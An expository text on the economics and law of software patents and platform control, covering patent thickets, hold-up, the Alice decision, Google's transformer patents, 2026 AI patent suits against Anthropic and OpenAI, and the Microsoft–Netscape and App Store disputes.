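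Suppose a program requires *N* patents, each with a different owner, and has no other costs, so its price equals the total royalty. Let *p* be that price as a fraction of the most any customer would pay. The share of potential customers who buy is *Q* = 1 − *p*. A single owner of all the patents would earn *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is 1/2.

Each of *N* separate owners chooses a royalty, *r*, and takes the others' royalties as given. If the others charge *R* in total, the total royalty is *p* = *R* + *r*, and the share of customers who still buy is 1 − *p*. The owner therefore earns *r*(1 − *R* − *r*), which is highest when *r* = (1 − *R*)/2, or equivalently *r* = 1 − *R* − *r* = 1 − *p*. All *N* owners face the same choice, so each charges 1 − *p*. The total royalty is then *p* = *N*(1 − *p*), so *p* = *N*/(*N* + 1).

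| Separate owners | Total price | Share of customers who buy | Owners' joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.083 |

With ten owners, the price is close to the most anyone would pay, and output falls from 0.50 to 0.09. The owners also lose, because each earns about 0.008 but would earn 0.025 if they agreed to charge 0.50 in total and split the money equally. An owner that raises its royalty keeps all the extra income from the remaining customers, while the other nine bear most of the loss from customers who leave.

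Owners can avoid this outcome by pooling their patents and selling one licence to all of them. Agreements among sellers normally raise prices, but this kind can lower them. American aircraft makers set up automatic cross-licensing during the First World War, at the insistence of the Secretary of the Navy, because so many companies held patents on different parts of an aeroplane. In radio, by contrast, Marconi's company held a patent on an early vacuum tube, and Lee De Forest had patented a much better one that infringed it. Neither side would license the other, so for a time nobody could use the better tube.

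The formula assumes that a product needs every patent and that owners never bargain with one another, so it describes the worst case for a patent thicket, not a typical royalty. Large companies often exchange licences and pay little or nothing in cash. Startups with no patents have less to offer in exchange. In a memo quoted by Communications of the ACM, Bill Gates warned that such companies would be "forced to pay whatever price the giants choose to impose" and proposed that Microsoft patent as much as it could.

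### Hold-up and the evidence from phones

Even one patent can be expensive if its owner asserts it after a product has gone on sale. Suppose a company sells a million devices a year at a profit of $50 each, and a patented method makes each device worth $1 more than a free alternative would. While designing the device, the company would pay no more than $1 million a year for a licence. Once the device is on sale, an injunction might stop all sales for the six months needed to replace the method, costing the company $25 million in profit. If the company thinks it has a 40 percent chance of losing in court, its expected loss is $10 million, so it may agree to pay several times what the method is worth.

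This is hold-up, the same problem that sellers face once they have invested in a platform. In *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (2007), Shapiro and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argued that the threat of an injunction lets the owner of even a weak patent negotiate an inflated royalty, and that the threat is most damaging when the patent covers a small part of a complex product. They proposed that courts give defendants time to redesign their products before an injunction takes effect.

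Research In Motion (RIM), the maker of the BlackBerry, developed wireless email independently, as did several other inventors at about the same time. One of them, Thomas Campana, failed to turn his version into a business. RIM learned about his patents ten years after it began development. NTP, which held the patents, sued RIM, and RIM paid $612 million under threat of an injunction that could have shut down its service. About two months later, in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the US Supreme Court ruled that a patent holder who wins a case is not automatically entitled to an injunction. Patent assertion entities have since found it much harder to get injunctions, because money can usually compensate a patent owner that has no product of its own.

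Critics of the hold-up theory point to phones, which use technologies patented by many companies. Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Lew Zaretzki added up the royalties patent owners reported and estimated that they came to about 3.4 percent of the value of mobile phones sold in 2016. The thicket formula would imply a far larger share. Phone sales had also grown enormously rather than collapsing, while quality improved and prices fell.

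This is strong evidence against the idea that many patents must lead to ruinous royalties. It does not rule out hold-up in individual cases, because an average can include both free exchanges and a few very large payments. Royalty totals also leave out the cost of lawsuits and of buying patents for defence, as in the Nortel sale. Owners of patents essential to a phone standard have usually promised to license them on fair and reasonable terms, but an app developer who receives a demand from a company like Lodsys may have no such promise to rely on.

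### Who enters, who builds and who gets sued

Cockburn and MacGarvie (2010), in *Entry and Patenting in the Software Industry*, studied how patents affected whether companies entered 27 software markets between 1990 and 2004, which anecdotes about lawsuits cannot show because they leave out companies that never started. They matched a directory of more than 19,000 companies with the patents relevant to each market. To separate the effect of patents from the appeal of promising markets, which attract both patents and startups, they also used court decisions that strengthened patents in some markets more than in others.

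A 10 percent increase in the number of patents relevant to a software market reduced the rate at which firms entered it by 3 to 8 percent. In a market that would otherwise attract 15 entrants, this means about one fewer. The effect could accumulate, since the number of patents in each market grew by an average of 22 percent a year. The effect was stronger for firms with no experience in other software markets. But companies that had applied for relevant patents of their own were two to three times as likely to enter as similar companies that had not.

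The average number of active firms per market rose from 74 in 1994 to 202 in 2004, so patents did not stop entry to these markets, though thickets seem to have slowed it. Thickets may also have made it harder to raise money. Startups in markets with denser thickets waited longer for their first venture capital (Cockburn and MacGarvie 2007, *Patents, Thickets, and the Financing of Early-Stage Firms*).

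Mann (2005), in *Do Patents Facilitate Financing in the Software Industry?*, drew on about 60 interviews with developers, investors, lenders and lawyers and rejected the view that patent thickets held startups back. He found that patents were of little use to startups without revenue, which could not afford to enforce them, but became more valuable as firms grew. Interviews can show how people use patents, but they are likely to miss founders who gave up before raising any money. Cockburn and MacGarvie's comparison across markets is therefore stronger evidence about entry.

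Patents may also affect later inventors who build on an earlier invention. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) studies what happened when the US appeals court for patent cases struck patents down. A computer assigns judges to cases at random, and some judges strike down patents more often than others, so Galasso and Schankerman could compare similar patents whose survival depended partly on which judges heard the case. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because important patents may be both more likely to survive and more likely to attract later work.

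When a patent lost its protection in court, later patents cited it about 50 percent more on average. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that new research caused it, rather than publicity from the case. It appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. The increase came entirely from patents owned by large companies, which small firms then began to build on.

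The result shows that large patent owners and small follow-on inventors sometimes fail to agree on a licence that would benefit both. But these patents were unusually valuable, and for most of them the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The result also doesn't show what would happen if nobody could get such patents, since some of the original inventions might then never have appeared.

*Patent Trolls: Evidence from Targeted Firms*, by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Scott Duke Kominers, examines which public companies patent assertion entities choose to sue, and compares these suits with patent suits by companies that sell products. An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's cash (roughly a typical difference between firms) nearly doubled its chance of being sued by an assertion entity. Cash from an unrelated line of business raised that chance about as much as cash from the product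 in dispute. Suits by companies that sell products showed no such pattern.

Plaintiffs with good claims also prefer defendants who can pay, so targeting companies with cash does not prove that the claims were bad. The finding about unrelated cash is harder to explain if suits simply follow infringement. Companies that settled or lost went on to cut their research substantially, compared with companies whose cases were dismissed. The study found little sign that the money reached the original inventors.

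*What Is a Patent Worth?* (2020), by Joan Farre-Mensa, Deepak Hegde and Alexander Ljungqvist, provides the strongest evidence that patents help small companies. It follows startups that had applied for a first patent since 2001. Some patent examiners are more lenient than others, and applicants cannot choose their examiner, so who gets a patent is partly a matter of luck. Five years later, startups that got a patent because of a lenient examiner had, on average, 55 percent higher growth in employment and 80 percent higher growth in sales than those that didn't get one. They also found it easier to raise money and produced more inventions.

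This comparison covers many industries and measures the advantage of having a patent when a similar startup does not. Some of the patent holder's growth may come at the expense of the startup without one, or of a third company that now has to avoid the patent. Seltzer also saw the benefit to software startups as partly circular, because they seek patents to satisfy investors, who treat patents as a sign of quality. A founder still gains from having one.

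### How *Alice* weakened software patents

American courts had long refused patents on abstract ideas. Epstein (2016), who generally favours comparing intellectual property with physical property, explains why in *The Basic Structure of Intellectual Property Law* by imagining a modern Pythagoras who could charge everyone for using his theorem. Researchers would owe tiny fees to thousands of people, and the fees would be very hard to collect. It is difficult to decide when a computer program is more than an abstract idea. From the 1980s, courts became increasingly willing to allow software patents, and in 1998 the appeals court for patent cases upheld a patent on a computerised system for managing mutual funds.

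The Supreme Court reversed the trend in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). Alice Corporation had patented a way to reduce the risk that only one party to a financial trade would pay. An intermediary kept a running record of what each party could afford and allowed only trades that both could complete. The court unanimously held that this was an old commercial idea and that running it on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable.

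Under *Alice*, a judge first asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the judge looks for an "inventive concept" that adds more than routine computing. A better way of organising a database can pass, but performing a familiar business practice on a computer usually fails. The appeals court used the same test in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025) to reject claims that applied ordinary machine learning to event schedules and television maps.

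*Alice* also weakened the bargaining position of holders of weak patents, because a judge can often decide eligibility at the start of a case, before the parties spend heavily on experts and documents. A defendant who can end a case over a weak patent for $50,000 instead of $500,000 no longer has a financial reason to settle for $200,000. A 2018 appeals decision, *Berkheimer v. HP*, gave holders back some of this leverage by holding that whether a computing step was routine could be a question of fact, which may have to wait until later in the case.

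The patent office's economists found that the chance of an eligibility rejection at first examination rose by 31 percent in the affected fields in the 18 months after *Alice*, and fell by 25 percent in the year after the office issued more lenient guidance in January 2019. In August 2025 the office told examiners to reject a claim as ineligible only if it was more likely than not to be so. The following month a panel that included the office's director, John Squires, overturned an eligibility rejection of an application about training machine-learning models. The office later made that decision binding on examiners.

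Judges do not have to follow the patent office's guidance, so a court may use *Alice* to invalidate a software patent that the office granted under the policy it adopted in 2025. The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would replace the court-made exceptions with a narrower list, but it had not become law by the end of that year. Patent holders also gained in 2025 when the office began refusing many more requests to reconsider patents it had already granted. These reviews test whether an invention was new and not obvious, and they usually cost less than a trial.

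### Pioneers, later claimants and newcomers

Software patents have rarely given the first successful company a lasting hold on a market. Apple came close with the iPhone's touch gestures. After Steve Jobs complained to Google, the first Android phones in the United States left out pinch-to-zoom, although their software already contained the code for it. Google restored the feature in 2010, within days of Apple suing the phone maker HTC. According to Seltzer, Apple's threats had delayed it by almost two years. The threats did not stop Android, and in 2011 Google agreed to pay $12.5 billion for Motorola Mobility, partly to acquire patents that could protect Android.

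Established companies have gained more as a group. They can trade licences with one another, and the studies of entry and court decisions suggest that their patents discourage smaller rivals. But they also pay a great deal to other patent holders. Bessen and Meurer estimated that, between 1984 and 1999, American public companies outside chemicals and drugs lost more from others' patents than they gained from their own. The estimate relies heavily on how far share prices fell when companies were sued, and those falls can exceed what the companies eventually paid. If it is even roughly right, large patent collections were an expensive form of defence for many firms.

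The clearest winners have been those who acquired or enforced a patent after someone else had built a successful product. RIM, for example, had already invested in wireless email before it learned of NTP's patents, so RIM's payment to NTP could not have encouraged RIM's work. Such a payment is mostly economic rent unless the prospect of it persuaded the original inventor to do the research. The money both sides spend on these disputes is a cost of rent-seeking, even when the patent is valid.

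A patent makes it easier for a startup to raise money and enter a market, but startups without patents still face those held by other companies. The *eBay* and *Alice* decisions reduced what patent holders could later demand, which probably helped companies without patents most. They also made it harder for a small inventor to stop a large company from using the inventor's idea. Neither decision affected the advantages a platform gets from its users, which a rival cannot acquire by designing around a patent claim.

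## Patents in AI: many grants and few lawsuits

Google holds patents on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. If any patents could give one company control of the AI industry, these would be the most likely to. OpenAI, Anthropic and many other companies have built their businesses on transformers, yet Google is not known to have sued any of them for infringement.

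### What Google's transformer patents cover

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In 2017, eight Google researchers described a transformer for translation in which an encoder read the whole original sentence and a decoder wrote the translation one token at a time.

Both parts used self-attention, a calculation that adjusts the model's representation of each token based on the others. The model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with all the keys to get weights, then uses the weights to average the values. In the phrase "river bank", if the weights for "bank" were 0.7 on "river" and 0.3 on "bank" itself, the new representation of "bank" would be 0.7 times the value for "river" plus 0.3 times the value for "bank".

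Google's first patent on the transformer, US 10,452,978, issued in 2019. Its main claim requires both an encoder and a decoder. The GPT models behind ChatGPT have no separate encoder. Their decoder predicts the next token from a single sequence containing the user's prompt and the answer so far. A common view is therefore that decoder-only models fall outside the patent.

That may be true of the first patent, but Google has others. While an application is pending, its owner can file a continuation, which keeps the same description but makes new claims. One of Google's continuations became the patent *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020). Its first claim describes a decoder with self-attention and doesn't mention an encoder network. A defendant could argue that the claim assumes an encoder, because the decoder must receive a representation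 of each input. A related Canadian patent, *Patent 3144674 Summary* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to GPT because one of its claims covers producing each output from earlier outputs through self-attention, with no separate encoder.

Google also applied for patents on decoder-only models, starting in October 2017, more than seven months before OpenAI released its first GPT model. The application, *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020), describes a method that joins the input to the tokens already generated, passes them through layers of self-attention, scores the possible next tokens and selects one. ChatGPT generates text in much the same way. Pages listing individual inventors' patents show that Google received patents under this title in January 2023 and January 2024 (Trea, *Ryan Sepassi*) and a third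 in July 2025 (Patent Leaderboard, *Etienne Pot*). Examiners often make applicants narrow their claims, so the granted patents may cover less than the application did.

The American patents should last until about 2038, and an owner can recover damages for infringement in the six years before it sues. Google has therefore lost little by waiting to sue. A court could still refuse its claim if Google's conduct had misled a rival into believing it would never sue.

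### Why no company has a patent monopoly

Google filed its first patent application on the transformer on May 23, 2017, twenty days before the paper appeared, and an inventor who publishes after filing loses no rights. Publication therefore doesn't explain why rivals were free to use the transformer. The paper did show rivals how it worked and made it harder for others to patent the same design later. Earlier papers likewise made it harder for Google to patent the design. The examiner of the 2020 patent cited work on self-attention from March 2017, two months before Google filed.

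The knowledge also spread as staff changed jobs. All eight inventors had left Google by 2023. Aidan Gomez co-founded the AI company Cohere, and Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI. People who left could take their expertise to a rival, but not the right to use the invention, because Google still owned the patents.

Secrecy may explain why AI companies don't patent more. A company can keep its training data and methods as trade secrets, which have no fixed expiry date, whereas a patent makes the method public. Outsiders can see a model's answers but not how its developer trained it, so a patent on a training method is also hard to enforce. The law firm Finnegan reports in *GenAI Patent Surge Extends Well Beyond Familiar Platform Firms* (2026) that energy, manufacturing and telecommunications companies are among those whose generative-AI patenting is growing fastest, and that the leading AI developers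 are not necessarily the leading patent owners. But secrecy can't explain why Google hasn't enforced patents it already has.

Fear of countersuits better explains Google's restraint. Google sells phones, advertising, cloud computing and its own AI models, so a large rival could search its own patents for any that Google infringes. OpenAI had few patents in its early years, but Microsoft, a major investor since 2019, had a very large collection. A lawsuit would also put Google's patents at risk, because the defendant could ask the court to invalidate them.

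OpenAI has since prepared for the same kind of conflict. In 2024 it pledged to use its patents only defensively, but MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) pointed out that the exceptions are broad. The pledge does not protect anyone who engages "in activities that harm us or our users", a phrase OpenAI could try to apply to a competitor. In Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn in Bloomberg Law* (2024), patent lawyer Dina Blikshteyn described stockpiling patents for defence as a well-established strategy.

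Universities and patent assertion entities have little to fear from countersuits, but they have not yet collected large sums from AI developers. Part of the reason is that many AI patents may not survive in court.

### *Recentive v. Fox* and weak AI patents

Recentive Analytics held patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to choose programmes for television stations in different cities. A model learned from past data, such as ticket sales, and updated its recommendations when conditions changed. Recentive sued the broadcaster Fox. It argued that applying machine learning to these tasks was new because people had previously done them by hand, but it did not claim to have invented a new kind of machine learning.

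In April 2025 the US appeals court for patent cases ruled against Recentive under the *Alice* test for abstract ideas. The court found nothing inventive in Recentive's use of machine learning to learn from data and update the results, because machine learning ordinarily does both. Restricting an abstract idea to one industry or performing a human task faster did not make it patentable. The patents did not explain how to improve the machine learning itself.

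This reasoning threatens the many patents that apply a known type of model to a new kind of data. It is less of a threat to Google's transformer patents, which describe a different way for the model to compute its answers. A defendant could still argue that self-attention is only arithmetic and therefore abstract, and courts have not settled that point.

In *Claiming the Attention Layer*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, Claire Baek warns that patent claims describing only what a transformer does are often open to validity challenges and may cover things earlier models already did. She recommends claiming specific operations inside the attention layer. Such claims are safer in court but usually cover fewer rival products.

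### What the counts show

The American patent office granted more than 32,000 patents in class G06N in 2025, about 75 times the 426 it granted in 2008. Only 53 lawsuits filed in federal district courts in 2025 asserted a patent from that class. Alexis Cohen, a patent lawyer at Sidley Austin, reports these figures in Bloomberg Law's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (2026).

The number of patents in class G06N is a rough measure of AI patents. The class covers neural networks and machine learning, but also quantum computing, and it leaves out many patents on chips and data retrieval that matter to AI. Examiners can put one patent in several classes, so the total includes inventions that merely use machine learning. The lawsuits Cohen describes concern detecting vaping and bullying, analysing heart scans and predicting how people will interact with vehicles. A count of lawsuits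 also misses companies that paid for a licence after receiving a letter.

The two totals are hard to compare because an owner can sue many years after a grant. At the 4.6 percent rate that Bessen estimated for software patents before *Alice*, about 1,500 of the patents granted in 2025 would eventually reach court. The true number could be much lower, since *Alice* and *Recentive* have made weak patents less useful. But a single year with 53 lawsuits doesn't show that owners will leave these patents unused.

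Cohen found that the vast majority of completed district court cases ended in a settlement, a voluntary dismissal or a ruling that the patent was invalid. Patent owners did better before the patent office's review board, where they at least partly won most of the time. The board's usual reviews do not consider whether an invention is an abstract idea and so ineligible for a patent. Cohen therefore concludes that eligibility is the bigger weakness of these patents.

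Her conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Defendants choose which patents to take to the board, so the cases there may differ from those that stay in court. Settlements are also hard to interpret unless the terms are public, because the defendant might have paid millions of dollars or the plaintiff might have given up without payment.

### The Shared AI License Foundation

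In 2026 Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), a group that licenses patents on foundation models. ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* (2026) also lists the payments company Block and the design-software company Figma as members. eBay and TD Bank Group joined as board observers. The list does not include Google or OpenAI.

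The companies will grant non-exclusive licences, so each owner can still license the same patent to others. They have filed or acquired more than 33,000 patents since 2019 across all their technologies, but the licences cover only patents on foundation models. Jamster Capital, led by John Amster, runs the group from day to day. Amster co-founded RPX, which buys patents and licences to protect its clients from assertion entities.

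SAIL has a similar purpose. Companies sometimes sell patents they no longer need, and the buyer may be an assertion entity. A licence normally survives such a sale. If Meta licensed a patent to Anthropic through SAIL and later sold it, the new owner could not use it to sue Anthropic for anything the licence allowed, but could still use it to sue OpenAI.

A startup that joined would get licences it could not have obtained by trading its own patents. How much that helped would depend on the membership fee and on whether the startup had to license its future patents in return. A startup that stayed out would get no protection, and it might become a more attractive target once an assertion entity could no longer sue the members. SAIL describes its goal as freedom of action for its members, and it mainly protects them.

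SAIL also does not protect against patents its members have never owned. Anthropic, one of its founders, faced at least two lawsuits over such patents in 2026.

### The University of Tennessee's suit against Anthropic

The University of Tennessee Research Foundation, which licenses the university's inventions, has accused Anthropic of infringing two patents with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The inventors applied for the patents in 2014, after work on computers modelled on the brain. The foundation wants damages and a permanent injunction. Anthropic denies the allegations and intends to defend the case. The most detailed public account is *AI's intellectual-property reckoning will not end with training data*, which Hetzscholdt published but ChatGPT wrote, so its interpretation of the dispute may be unreliable.

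One of the claims describes a network of artificial neurons that produces repeating patterns and controls a device, such as a motor, when it predicts that a component will fail. The network must form a two-dimensional grid, with neurons at the edge for input and output. The foundation compares this with separate parts of Claude Code. It argues that a scheduler for background tasks produces the repeating patterns, that the layout of the text window is the grid, and that running out of room for the conversation is a component failure.

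Anthropic needs to defeat only one of these comparisons to avoid infringing the claim. Hetzscholdt's analysis lists eight groups of requirements. If the foundation had an independent 80 percent chance of proving each one, its chance of proving all eight would be 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. The chances are not independent, because a judge who reads one term broadly may read the others broadly too. The arithmetic still shows why a long, specific claim is hard to apply to a product the patent's inventors never imagined.

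The second patent may fit software somewhat better. It covers an array of circuit elements that a processor can set up as either neurons or connections between them. The foundation says that Claude's separate AI agents are neurons and that the messages between them are connections. As support, it cites Anthropic research and talks in which staff used words such as "neurons" and "circuits" for parts of a model. Anthropic can answer that the patent requires electronic components and that its staff were describing mathematics.

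According to Hetzscholdt, the foundation says only that Anthropic has known about the patents since around the time it received the complaint. If Anthropic didn't know about them earlier, they probably contributed nothing to Claude Code, and a royalty would resemble RIM's payment to NTP over the BlackBerry.

### Many Worlds and the attention suits

On August 31, 2026, Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI in the Eastern District of Texas over five patents. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (2026) reports that Many Worlds wants royalties, an injunction and extra damages for deliberate infringement. The products it accuses of infringing include ChatGPT's search and memory features and the tools OpenAI sells for searching a customer's files.

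One of the patents covers a method of searching by meaning. Software turns each document and the user's question into lists of numbers, called vectors, and returns the documents whose vectors form the smallest angle with the question's. Many AI products find information in roughly this way, so a ruling for Many Worlds could expose many companies besides OpenAI to similar claims.

Many Worlds traces its patents to applications filed as early as 2011, but the patent office issued two of the five in May 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. An applicant that keeps a family of applications open can write new claims to cover what competitors sell, including products that did not exist when it first applied, provided that its original description supports them. Karthik Kumar, a partner at Finnegan, says companies are using this approach more for AI.

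Many Worlds expects OpenAI to argue that the patents cover abstract ideas, and has prepared the reply that its combination of steps is inventive even if the underlying ideas are abstract. The location of OpenAI's facilities also matters, because a plaintiff can generally sue an American company for patent infringement only where the company is incorporated or has an established place of business. Many Worlds points to a data-centre campus in Denton County, Texas, where it says OpenAI has exclusive use of part of the computing capacity. If the court agrees that this counts as an established place of business, renting a data centre there could expose an AI company to lawsuits in a district that patent owners have long favoured.

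Neither this case nor the University of Tennessee's had produced a reported ruling on infringement or validity by early December 2026.

Other patent owners followed. *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), another ChatGPT analysis, reports that the Texas company sued both in Delaware on November 12, 2026. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* also reports a suit by a Texas company over the use of attention in training Claude. Flinn's applications date from 2015 and 2016, before Google's first transformer filing. But researchers had described attention for translation in 2014, so Flinn will have to show that its patents cover something those researchers had not described.

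The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has meanwhile filed three patent suits against cloud companies since May 2026 (Robert 2026, *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?*). None of these plaintiffs is a leading seller of AI models, which fits the view that the risk of countersuits deters leading sellers from suing.

### The forecast of a delayed wave

Cohen expects far more lawsuits over the next several years because that happened with smartphones. Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and sued HTC in 2010, and other phone makers were soon suing one another. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the suits of 2026 came after a similar delay. Kumar also expects a wave of lawsuits, which he says "is being seeded now but has not yet fully arrived".

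Cohen and Kumar work for firms that earn fees by preparing companies for patent disputes, and SAIL's managers also benefit from the threat of such disputes. Their forecasts could still be right, because the stock of patents is growing quickly, AI companies can pay more than they could in 2022, and patent owners have begun to sue.

The patent office has also made older patents harder to challenge. Its director has rejected many requests to review patents more than six years into their terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Takes Fight Over Patent Office Rules to the Supreme Court* (2026). Google argued that the office had exceeded its authority, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Law360 reported in *High Court Won't Hear Google's 'Settled Expectations' Case*. Anthropic may therefore struggle to get the office to review the University of Tennessee's patents, and may have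 to contest them in court. The same practice could protect Google's first transformer patent.

The comparison with smartphones is weaker in two ways. Apple sued HTC four years before *Alice*, when defendants were less likely to get a software case ended early. Phone makers also sued one another, whereas universities and small patent owners brought the AI suits of 2026. More AI lawsuits therefore seem likely, but a repeat of the phone makers' suits against one another does not, at least while the large AI developers continue to avoid suing each other.

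More lawsuits would not necessarily threaten the leading AI companies' positions. Galetovic, Haber and Zaretzki found that royalties were a small share of the value of phones sold even after years of litigation. Since the *eBay* decision, plaintiffs that don't sell a competing product have found it hard to get injunctions, so Many Worlds is more likely to win money than to shut down part of ChatGPT. Google does sell competing models and would have a better case for an injunction, but it has far more to lose if its rivals sue in return.

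## How platform owners control access and set fees

A developer who infringes no patents still needs Apple's permission to sell in the App Store. Platform owners have several ways to give or withhold such permission, and can use them to charge firms that build on the platform or to hold back a firm that might replace it.

### Seven means of control

Technical interfaces determine what outside programs can do on a platform. In January 2013 Twitter launched Vine, a video app that let people find their Facebook friends. The same day, Facebook cut off Vine's access to the interface it used to find them. Vine still worked, but new users had more trouble finding people they knew. AI companies can cut off access to their models in the same way.

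Platform owners can require that they review and approve each product. Apple checks apps and updates before they appear in the App Store, which helps keep out malware and fraud. Its guidelines also cover business matters, such as how an app may take payment.

Payment rules let a platform owner collect its commission automatically. Apple has generally required apps that sell digital goods, such as game currency, to use its own payment system, which deducts the commission before paying the developer. Apps that sell taxi rides or clothes use other payment systems and owe no commission.

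Defaults work because few people change them. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, although users could choose another. Platform owners can also use ranking to favour their own products. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service prominently in search results while demoting rival comparison sites. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

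An owner can also bundle its own product with the platform at no extra charge, so a rival has to persuade people to look for an alternative to what they already have.

A platform owner can copy a product that an outside developer invented. In 2002 Apple released a version of its Sherlock search tool that did much of what Watson, an independent Mac program, already did. Developers still call this being "sherlocked".

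### The legal rights behind these controls

Technical barriers would be weaker if outsiders could legally work around them. Guggenberger traces platform owners' property-like control of their networks to several areas of law, and compares that control to the enclosure of common meadows in England.

Contract law lets a platform owner enforce terms of service that forbid copying data or building a competing product. These terms bind only people who accept them, but most platforms are hard to use without accepting them.

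Intellectual property law covers the platform's code and methods, and trade secret law protects information the owner keeps confidential, such as a ranking formula. These rights have limits. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court allowed Google to copy about 11,500 lines of code that defined Java's interfaces. But copying an interface does not give a rival access to the platform's users.

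Anti-hacking law can protect a platform owner's control over access. Power Ventures let people manage their accounts on several social networks from one website. Facebook told it to stop and blocked its computers, but Power Ventures bypassed the block with its users' permission. In 2016 an appeals court ruled that Power Ventures had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had refused access. The ruling made it harder for people to use several networks at once.

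Guggenberger adds privacy law and the rules that shield platforms from liability for what users post. He concludes that concentration online results mainly from how the law designs these rights, rather than from network effects, the usual explanation. The telephone industry supports his view because phone companies must connect one another's calls. Customers of a small company can therefore reach everyone, and the largest company can't keep the benefit of its size for itself.

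His remedy is to narrow owners' rights and expand what everyone may use. But those rights also help owners exclude spammers and data thieves. Facebook once gave outside apps generous access to information about users' friends, and the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million people. Narrower rights alone might also achieve little. Even if Facebook could not have sued Power Ventures, it could have kept trying to block the company, so a rival that needs reliable access needs a rule requiring the owner to provide it.

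### How much to open, and when to absorb

Platform owners can lose money by controlling too much, because developers need something to build on. In *Growth and Innovation in Software Ecosystems*, Parker, Smith and Van Alstyne (2013) compare a platform owner to a landlord whose tenants can all use the same land at once. Their draft model covers how much code the owner should release to developers and how soon it should absorb what they make.

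Suppose a platform has 100 units of code, and users will pay the square root of the number of units they get, in millions of dollars. They would pay $10 million for the whole platform. If the owner releases 16 units, anyone can give those away as a basic platform worth $4 million, so the owner can charge only $6 million for the full one. But developers build products on the released code, and the owner takes 25 percent of their sales, which in millions of dollars equal 16 times the fourth root of the number of units released.

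| Code released | Owner's charge to users ($m) | Developers' sales ($m) | Owner's 25% share ($m) | Owner's total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 16 | 4 | 13 |
| 16 | 6 | 32 | 8 | 14 |
| 81 | 1 | 48 | 12 | 13 |

The owner does best by releasing 16 units. Beyond that, developers keep gaining, but the owner loses more from users than it collects from developers. Parker and colleagues use Myspace to illustrate the danger of releasing too little. Myspace tried to build every feature itself, while Facebook invited outside developers. The two companies differed in many other ways, so the example can't show how much openness mattered.

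In the model, the owner eventually absorbs each app into the platform, so buyers can save money by waiting. A developer can therefore charge only *r*/(*r* + *χ*) of what an app is worth, where *r* is the annual interest rate and *χ* is the annual rate at which the owner absorbs apps. With an interest rate of 10 percent and an average wait of 10 years (*χ* = 0.1), an app worth $100 sells for $50. If the average wait falls to two and a half years (*χ* = 0.4), the same app sells for $20. Absorbing apps sooner gives later developers more to build on but weakens the incentive to write them. Governments face the same trade-off when they set the length of a patent.

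The draft's abstract recommends that large platforms charge developers more and absorb less, but its introduction recommends the reverse. The model is therefore more useful for explaining the trade-off than for predicting what a particular company will do. It also assumes that each developer is too small to threaten the platform owner, but Microsoft saw Netscape as a threat.

### Microsoft and Netscape

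Netscape released its Navigator browser in 1994, and it soon became the most popular way to use the web. Microsoft saw it as a threat to Windows. Navigator also ran on the Mac and other systems, and programmers could write software that relied on the browser instead of on Windows. If enough of them did, people could buy a computer without Windows and still run the programs they wanted. Bill Gates warned his staff in May 1995 that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system".

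According to the trial court's findings, Microsoft proposed in June 1995 that Netscape stop competing for browser users on Windows 95. Netscape refused. Microsoft then waited until October, two months after Windows 95 went on sale, to give Netscape technical information it needed.

Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year on its browser, Internet Explorer, and included it free with Windows. Its Windows licences barred computer makers from removing the browser's icon. AOL, a leading internet provider, agreed to favour Explorer in exchange for a place on the Windows desktop. When Apple hesitated to make Explorer the Mac's default browser, Microsoft threatened to stop producing Office for the Mac.

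By one measure, Navigator's share of browser use fell from about 80 percent in January 1996 to about 55 percent in November 1997. A year later Netscape agreed to sell itself to AOL. Explorer had improved a great deal by then, so Microsoft's restrictions don't account for the whole decline.

In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, mainly through its restrictions on computer makers, its deals with other companies and a design that made Internet Explorer hard to remove. The court accepted some of Microsoft's technical reasons, including those for sometimes overriding a user's choice of browser. It also overturned an order to split the company in two. A later settlement required Microsoft to disclose more of its interfaces and let computer makers hide its browser.

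Nobody can know whether Navigator would have displaced Windows, and the court did not require proof that it would have. Microsoft's treatment of Navigator may also have discouraged other startups. Parker and colleagues write, without giving figures, that venture capital firms cut funding for companies whose products Microsoft might bundle into Windows.

### Apple's fee and *Epic v. Apple*

Microsoft charged developers nothing to sell Windows programs. Apple, by contrast, kept 30 percent of the price of each app when it opened the App Store in 2008. It later applied the same rate to digital purchases inside apps. Developers of free apps with no digital purchases pay only an annual fee, normally $99.

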